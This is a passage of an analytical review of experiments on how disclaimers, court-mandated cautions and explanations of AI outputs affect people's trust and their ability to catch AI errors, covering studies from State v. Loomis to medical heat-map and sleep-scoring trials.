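In the first two experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chat assistant and could change their answers. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

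Across the experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion later followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Participants without that feedback followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so a perfect record did not increase their trust. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors.

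The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what they would have got by guessing. A lawyer knows far more about her own case and would notice some errors without help, though only in the documents she reads.

Jones and colleagues did not test any advance information, so their results don't show that experience outweighs it. The speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues is better evidence for that, since the stated accuracy lost most of its influence once participants saw how the model had performed. Together, these studies suggest that experience outweighs advance information only when people find out which outputs were wrong, because they otherwise learn little from it. A good statement of limits is therefore most valuable in work where errors stay hidden.

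### The cautions in State v. Loomis

American courts have tried written limitations where the stakes are much higher. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, rates offenders' risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the program had arrived at his scores.

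In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence but set conditions for future cases. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

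- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
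- Northpointe developed the program for corrections staff who make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update the list as new evidence appeared, such as a completed Wisconsin study. It expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score.

These cautions are far more specific than a general warning, but they leave out how often the scores are wrong. A judge who reads that the program may score minority offenders too high does not learn by how much, or whether the score in front of him is inflated. The list gives him no basis for deciding whether to ignore the score, lower it by an amount he chooses, or use it as it stands.

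Loomis's report already carried a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in sentencing. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, a claim nobody can check. After the ruling, law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

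No published experiment seems to have tested the court's warnings on judges. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) came closest in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, which asked 878 Americans with jury experience whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. One possible reason the decisions didn't change is that bail is a yes-or-no choice, so a risk estimate can fall from 70% to 60% without changing the answer.

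Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the program's predictions were not very accurate. The researchers got a clear effect only when they combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Participants then followed the program less, but the drop was greater when its advice was more accurate.

The court adopted the cautions because it expected them to help judges weigh the scores, but the nearest available evidence gives little support for that expectation. The evidence is indirect, since bail decisions differ from sentencing and judges have training and experience that jurors lack.

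### Standing disclaimers in chat assistants

The most familiar warning is the short line shown to ChatGPT users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which stays the same whether they ask about a drug dose or a birthday poem. Users can't learn from it which answers fail, how often they fail or how to recognise one that has.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their minds. Students who saw a prominent warning switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning.

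The title slightly overstates the result, because the margin of error includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching. Kıyak and colleagues point out that the students gave the advice unusually little weight even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice specifically.

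In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found more support for disclaimers. They gave 400 people advice from a language model on two difficult tasks: logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimates of quantities in images. They compared a disclaimer that stayed on screen with two other changes, highlighting the words the model was least certain of and removing the direct answer so that people had to work it out from the advice. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance the most and did not significantly slow people down. The other two changes reduced overreliance but took more time and did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

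However, the disclaimer's advantage appeared only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model. So a standing disclaimer can help in some conditions, perhaps when people are able to check an argument themselves and also have the time, which a lawyer with 40,000 documents lacks.

General scepticism about AI may also fail to make users doubt a specific answer. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Spearing and others in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Longer training may not stop users from being misled either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT.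 Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower. Because every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them.

There is very little evidence from AI tools that users stop noticing a warning they see every day, though the idea is plausible and many people assume it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people felt it had influenced them. For the texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5 for influence, and Todkar interprets this low score as a sign that people had learned to ignore banners.

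But texts about AI with no disclaimer scored 3.12 on the same question. Those texts had no warning to influence anyone, so the ratings are a poor guide to whether people noticed the warnings in other texts. The study also did not examine whether the influence faded from one text to the next. To measure that, researchers would have to spend weeks following people who use an assistant at work, plant occasional errors, and record whether they check less as the warning becomes familiar.

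Noticing the disclaimer may not be enough either. One of Todkar's respondents who noticed it felt more confident in the AI because it seemed aware of its own limitations.

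## Explanations of individual outputs

An explanation of each output might help the lawyer decide which of the tool's marks to doubt, because it changes from one mark to the next, while a standing disclaimer stays the same. Suppose the review tool marks two emails relevant and highlights the words that most influenced each mark. In the first email, the highlighted words are "keep the Hartley figures out of the minutes", and she can quickly see that the mark is probably right. In the second, they are part of the standard confidentiality notice at the bottom, so she has good reason to suspect a mistake.

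Designers use four main kinds of output explanation. *Feature weights* show how much each fact about a case, such as a patient's pulse, raised or lowered the output. Highlighted words are a simple version of this. A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that influenced the model most. *Examples* are earlier cases that the model treats as similar to the new one. *Written reasons* are sentences that argue for the output, and a language model now usually writes them.

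### The dispute over explainability

Supporters of explanations argue that they help people oversee AI tools. A supervisor who gets only a yes or a no can accept it or redo the work, but has no reasoning to examine. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), supporters in medicine expect explanations to let doctors check recommendations more easily, make better decisions and account for those decisions afterwards.

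Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that existing methods can't deliver these benefits for individual patients. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show that the model relied on the right part of the lung, but not what in that area mattered or whether it was a sensible basis for the diagnosis. The doctor has to guess, and may assume too readily that the basis was sound. They recommended rigorous testing instead, both where the model was developed and elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations. Doctors already take this approach with some drugs, prescribing them because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

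A model's test result is an average, so it doesn't identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. A doctor has to decide about an individual patient and may have to justify that decision to the family. To show that explanations provide what she needs, researchers have to find that people who see them reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones.

Fok and Weld (2023) took a middle position in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the output. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Checking a route already drawn through a large maze is quicker than finding one. Explanations reduced overreliance when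 the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when they stood to earn more for a correct answer. The researchers concluded that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit.

A simplified version of that calculation is:

> Checking is worthwhile if: chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

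Suppose the lawyer expects 5% of marks to be wrong and thinks she will lose an hour later for each error she misses. She then loses an average of three minutes (5% of 60) for each mark she accepts unchecked, so she will spend ten seconds checking a highlighted sentence but not ten minutes reading a contract.

The verification argument also implies that highlighting can't help her check the documents the tool leaves unflagged. In the invented test on 10,000 documents, 490 of the 650 documents the tool flagged were irrelevant, and highlighted sentences would let her dismiss many of those quickly. But the tool also missed 40 relevant documents among the 9,350 it left unflagged, and those are the errors most likely to get her client into trouble. No single sentence can prove that a document is irrelevant, so she has to read the whole document to check, whatever explanation comes with it.

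A heat map on a medical image shows a doctor which part of a mole influenced the model, but she still has to judge whether that part looks malignant, as she would have without the AI.

### Explanations make people feel better informed

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations, published over five years at leading conferences. Explanations generally made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on measured understanding and on trust. So, as with written descriptions of a system, people's ratings are a poor guide to what they have learned from output explanations.

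In a study by Kraft and colleagues, professionals trusted an AI model more when it explained its suggestions. Sleep specialists diagnose some disorders by counting arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep. Eight professional scorers marked arousals in overnight recordings from a German clinic, with an AI model suggesting where each one began. On a ten-point scale, their average trust in the AI was 7.3 when it gave suggestions alone and 8.8 when it also explained them. They rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the AI with explanations.

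The explained version added several kinds of information, so it is impossible to tell which of them raised trust. Scorers could see which signals had influenced each suggestion, how confident the model was at each moment, how confident it had to be to make a suggestion, and which signals mattered most overall. They rated the confidence display (8.5) about as helpful as the explanations of single suggestions (8.4).

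It is also doubtful that the explanations justified more trust. According to the chart of overall importance, the model relied most on breathing and pulse. Under the American guidelines, an arousal must be visible in the brain waves. One scorer noticed that the AI used very different data from a human evaluator, and another wanted it to give more weight to brain waves. Yet the eight rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility, and all of them said that they understood the explanations completely. (Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have distorted the importance of some signals, in which case the explanations were plausible but partly wrong.)

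Another scorer thought the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. This scorer's results with the AI were among the poorest, and Kraft and colleagues consider the trust misplaced. A different scorer said work "went much faster" with explanations. That was true when the AI helped from the start, but this scorer took about twice as long with explanations when using the AI to review finished work.

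Professionals' opinions of explanations can also be unrelated to how the explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. An AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses, and explaining the suggestion with feature weights did not increase its influence. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to have acted on them.

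Much of the medical research can't show whether explanations work. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 papers in detail and rejected 84 because they included no evaluation with users. The 82 they kept all tested explanations from real models on suitable users. Their review covers how researchers evaluate explanations and does not calculate an average benefit, but they write that the value of explanation methods still needs to be proven in practice.

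### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Understanding a model better may not help people find its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's unusual features.

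Clinicians had a similar difficulty with heat maps in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. As Miliard describes in *JAMA research*, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

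Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps offered little or no protection, although the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

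Explanations sometimes add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

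The most favourable result for professionals comes from dermatologists diagnosing melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But only 34 of them improved, and 20 got worse. The explanations used the visual features that dermatologists look for, which should make them easier to check against the image than a patch of colour. An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

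The sleep study seems more impressive, since Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to review their own work. The table shows where that number comes from. It measures performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the scoring matches the clinic's original exactly.

| How scorers used the AI | AI alone | Scorer with AI | Scorer with AI ÷ AI alone | Median minutes |
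|---|---|---|---|---|
| For review, no explanations | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 |
| For review, with explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 |
| From the start, no explanations | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 |

The 30% is the rise from 0.69 to 0.90. Part of that rise occurred because the AI itself did worse on the recording with explanations, so the researchers divided by a smaller number. The scorers' own F1 score rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. When they had the AI from the start, their score was lower with explanations. Each row also used a different patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers, so an easy or difficult patient could account for any of these differences.

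The measured effect of the AI also depends on the reference used. When Kraft and colleagues compared the results with a consensus of the scorers' own unaided judgements, the AI did not improve performance. It seems to have moved scorers closer to the clinic's way of scoring, which the developers had used to train it.

Some studies can't detect overreliance because the AI in them never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the AI advice in the study was correct. Explanations that only made people more likely to follow advice would have produced the same result.

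### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), including Ghassemi, asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. For each participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also got a heat map, similar images or written reasons from the language model GPT-4V.

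Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

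There were only two possible answers, so a drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong means that more people gave its wrong answer. Written reasons therefore made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose more when the AI was wrong, partly because people had already answered many of the photographs it got right correctly on their own, which left less room for agreement to rise. Still, people clearly weren't using the reasons to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

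Whether written reasons help on balance depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when it was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, the gain and the loss cancel out when:

> 4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 58%

When the tool was right 83% of the time, as in the study, written reasons gave better results than a bare prediction. If the tool were right only half the time, they would do more harm than a bare prediction, assuming people reacted in the same way. These estimates are rough because the overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant, and the extra loss from written reasons was only just significant (p = 0.035) in a study with many comparisons.

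Lay people also seemed unable to judge the quality of what they read. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did roughly 9 to 12 points better with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the written explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. That is a recognised warning sign, but someone without training could not know how much weight to give it. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons persuade because they read like a complete diagnosis, whereas people have to interpret a heat map for themselves. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

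The study's other main group, 153 primary care doctors, had the much harder task of entering up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best without any explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

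Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. If a doctor wrongly suspects eczema and then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of ringworm, she has followed bad advice without lowering her score.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat more informative, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But one of the measures behind this result has the same flaw. Participants counted as "deferential" if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, which would include someone who ignored the AI completely but couldn't identify those few images.

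Written reasons did help the doctors in another way, by bringing their confidence closer in line with their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, written reasons made the match worse when the AI was wrong. This supports the researchers' view that doctors check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. The lawyer is more like the doctors when the tool explains why an email is relevant to a dispute she knows well, and more like the lay people when it explains a spreadsheet of derivatives trades.

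### How much detail to give

A medium-length explanation may work best if a brief one leaves users with nothing to check and a long one overwhelms them. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* with 97 students who had no programming background. The students judged whether answers from an AI model that turns ordinary questions into database queries were correct. The model was right on 17 of the 30 questions.

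One group saw only the model's confidence. A second also saw which words of the question had most influenced the query. The third saw all of that plus a plain-English description of each step of the query.

| Level of detail | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (confidence only) | 69% | 51% | 17 |
| Medium (with highlighted words) | 69% | 51% | 18 |
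| High (with every step) | 73% | 55% | 36 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that medium detail is a good balance between too little and too much reliance on the model. The acceptance rates barely support this, since they were nearly identical in the low and medium groups. With high detail, students accepted about four percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers and took twice as long. Each group judged about 60% of the answers correctly, only slightly better than the 57% they would have got by accepting everything.

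Changes in the groups over the session provide some better evidence for medium detail. Students learned after each question whether they had judged it correctly. Accuracy tended to rise in the medium group and fall in the other two, and only the medium group spent more time on later questions. Trust also fell least in the medium group, which Rai and colleagues treat as an advantage. But the model was wrong on 13 of 30 questions, often with a displayed confidence above 99%, so a bigger fall in trust might have been more appropriate.

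Six of the eight professional sleep scorers also preferred medium detail, and the other two wanted more. But Kraft and colleagues did not test whether medium detail led to better scoring.

### Making users decide first

Since explanations alone often fail to make people think, some designers make users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. If the two differ, the user has a reason to look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the AI's answer, in *To Trust or to Think*. According to Rai and colleagues' summary, these designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people preferred and trusted systems that demanded less mental effort, even when they did worse using them.

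A supplier that relies on customer ratings would therefore probably remove the more effective design. The sleep scorers had similar preferences. Six of the eight wanted the AI's help from the start, and one cited greater speed and confidence. Reviewing their own work with the AI took about twice as long as using it from the start.

The extra time may have improved the results. Clinicians usually rely on the total number of arousals, which scorers tended to undercount. When they scored first and then reviewed their work with the AI, they undercounted by about 24 percentage points less than when they used it from the start. Using the AI from the start also let one scorer take a shortcut, checking only the stretches it had marked and finishing in five minutes. Someone who has to score the whole recording first can't do that. But the different recordings are a problem for this comparison too,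 so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues found less support for having people decide before they see the AI's prediction. Half of their participants did this, while the other half saw the prediction first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both halves, for both lay people and doctors. The researchers still recommend deciding first, because more participants appeared deferential when they saw the prediction first. Among doctors given written reasons, the share who appeared deferential was 19 percentage points higher. With 153 doctors in eight groups, that is a difference of only three or four people, and it depends on the flawed measure of deference.

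People can commit to a correct answer and still abandon it. The physicians Chanda and colleagues studied answered before seeing the tool's answer, yet gave up most of their correct answers when a wrong one seemed to have a supporting source. Committing first could also make people too stubborn to accept a good correction.

Marking all 40,000 documents before seeing the tool's marks would take the lawyer so long that there would be little point in having the tool. She could mark a random sample of 200 first and then compare. The tool's marks could still influence her judgement on the other 39,800, but she would learn how often the tool is wrong on documents from her own case, and perhaps which kinds of document it tends to get wrong.

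### What carries over to general disclosures

A help page probably doesn't persuade people the way written reasons do. Lay people read an argument about a particular mole while they were deciding about it. The lawyer's help page contains no argument about any particular email, and she may have read it months ago. The experiments on general texts about AI found no average effect on trust, which also suggests that a description is less persuasive than a reason for a specific answer.

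The study of apartment prices tested something closer to a general disclosure, because participants saw the same formula for every apartment. Its results suggest a risk for suppliers who want to show more of the model's workings on the screen. People can learn how a model works and still become worse at spotting its mistakes if the information distracts them from the case in front of them. A help page that the lawyer reads beforehand may not distract her in this way, but nobody has tested this.

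Published test results could still help users where heat maps failed. A heat map of one 84-year-old's lungs can't show that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, because the pattern appears only across many patients. A table of error rates by age would show it, which is why the designers of model cards asked for results broken down by group. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had no such table, so it is unknown whether they would have used one.

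General disclosures can also make output explanations more useful by telling people what they can check with them. The supplier of the review tool could add this to its help page:

> The highlighted words influenced the mark most, but they do not show that it is correct. If they are unrelated to your request, it's worth reading the document. We cannot highlight a reason for leaving a document unmarked.

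The last sentence matters most to the lawyer. She can judge how much the tool has missed only if she knows its recall on similar documents or reads a sample of the documents it didn't flag.

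## When a disclosure works as reassurance

Suppose the supplier of the review tool replaced its description of the model with this:

> Our assistant uses an algorithm to analyse your documents, because this allows it to determine which of them are relevant.

The lawyer already knew that the tool uses an algorithm to mark documents as relevant, so she learns nothing from the disclosure. If she trusts the tool more after reading it, the disclosure has only reassured her. The same is true if a false description raises her trust, or if she trusts the tool more because the help page has a "How it works" section that she never opens.

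Comparing people who read a disclosure with people who don't can't detect this, because an informative text about a good tool should raise trust too. Researchers need a third group that reads an empty text. They can then split the effect of the real text into two parts:

> effect of the real text = (trust with the empty text − trust with no text) + (trust with the real text − trust with the empty text)

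If trust averages 4.0 with no disclosure, 4.6 with an empty disclosure and 4.8 with the real one, then 0.6 of the 0.8-point rise is reassurance. The other 0.2 comes from the content, but it isn't necessarily a benefit, since false content could have produced it.

Few experiments include a comparison text that explains nothing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, for example, written explanations raised trust compared with charts alone, but without such a text we can't tell how much of the increase came from the explanations' content. Nearly all the evidence below concerns explanations of AI outputs, so it applies to help pages only by analogy.

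### Explanations with no content

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, even though it added no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

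Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this by asking 30 people with a background in IT to use an app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten participants got no explanation of how the app worked. Ten got empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie needs, and saw how certain it was of each recommendation. The table shows how many in each group agreed with four statements.

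| Statement | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processes the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

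Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, even in such small groups. The empty explanations also seem to have changed what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

The choice of salad is weaker evidence than the ratings. One of the "empty" texts promised that the recommended meal would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although that reason is empty, the text still promised the best result, which the four people who chose the salad said they wanted for the mother. The app was also a mock-up, so participants couldn't check whether its advice was good.

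In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen found less sign of reassurance in a larger experiment. They asked 189 Americans to decide when various people should start drawing their state pension. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer. One group also got a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to receive higher monthly payments. A second group got an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third group got no explanation.

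In the test that followed, people who had read useful explanations were off by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. Readers of the useful and empty explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI that wrote them. But those who had read empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who had read none.

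The researchers measured satisfaction, which is not the same as trust. A plausible reason the empty text reassured no one is that participants saw how far off they were after every case. Their satisfaction followed their own performance more closely than the type of explanation. The diet app gave no such feedback. That reason would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that a stated accuracy loses most of its influence once people see how a model performs. If so, an empty help page will reassure the lawyer most when she rarely finds out which marks were wrong.

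Adding an explanation doesn't always raise trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but made-up explanations than when it gave none. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and participants tended to stick with their own.

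In Langer's study, an empty reason was less effective than a real one when the researcher had 20 pages to copy, presumably because people paid more attention to a request that would take up their time. Eiband and colleagues did not test a high-stakes task, so it is uncertain whether a doctor choosing a drug dose would be as easy to satisfy as someone choosing lunch.

### Numbers and technical language

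An explanation may impress readers because they can't understand it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed people videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. All three made the same moves. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary English, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. Participants didn't know that the numbers were the software's estimates of how good each possible move was.

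The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, understandability and their confidence in each robot. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, although the numbers did not show why the software chose one move over another.

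On every quality except intelligence, the online workers preferred the robot that announced its moves to the one with numbers. On intelligence, they had no clear favourite among the three robots. Some were impressed by the numbers for a different reason. As one put it, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

The rankings don't really support the claim in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), Ehsan and Riedl's earlier paper about the same study, that the numbers increased trust. Over all five qualities, the robot with numbers came last. The online workers had less confidence in it than in the robot that announced its moves, and the AI students had about the same confidence in both. The study also had no silent robot for comparison. It therefore shows that people can mistake obscurity for intelligence, but not that they will depend on a system because of it.

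The robot that gave reasons did best with both groups, but it may have been popular partly because the reasons were reassuring. A separate language program wrote them by imitating what a person making those moves might have been thinking. They sounded sensible, but they were not a record of the calculations that determined the moves.

Ehsan and Riedl showed the numbers in good faith, and they call the unintended harm an explanation can do an "explainability pitfall". They distinguish a pitfall from a dark pattern, a design that deliberately tricks users, but warn that a supplier who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. On the lawyer's help page, the pitfall could be a table of scores on tests she has never heard of. She might conclude that the supplier is rigorous, even if none of the tests involved legal documents. A colleague with some training in AI might be even more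 impressed, because he would expect to be able to make sense of the scores if he had the time.

### Explanations that match what readers believe

Readers who know the subject well can check whether an explanation makes sense, but this doesn't tell them whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a heat map highlights the diseased part of a lung. A radiologist will probably approve, even if the model relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray and the map failed to show that.

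*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants looked at invented heat maps and rated the model behind each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each map highlighted either the right area for the task or an irrelevant one, and had a very high or very low score beside it for how faithful it was to the model. The researchers had explained the score beforehand and told everyone that all the models were 97% accurate.

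One task was to tell two lung conditions apart on X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students did not. Another was to tell male from female butterflies. The researchers taught this to the students but not to the doctors. The table shows how much higher participants rated a model when the map highlighted the right area.

| Participants and task | Map faithful to the model | Map not faithful to the model |
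|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Students after a short lesson, butterflies | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Doctors, butterflies | −0.1 | +0.3 |

If a map accurately shows that a model relies on an irrelevant part of the lung, a doctor has good reason to reject the model. But an unfaithful map shows almost nothing about the model, so the area it highlights should not affect a doctor's rating. The doctors still rated the model 1.1 points higher when an unfaithful map matched their own judgment. One of them wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

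The students made the same mistake with butterflies after a short lesson, so the mistake seems to come from knowing the right answer rather than from medical training. Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of their four comparisons reliably supports this. Both groups were small. An unfamiliar score is also easy to ignore, so a clearer warning that a map was unreliable might have worked better.

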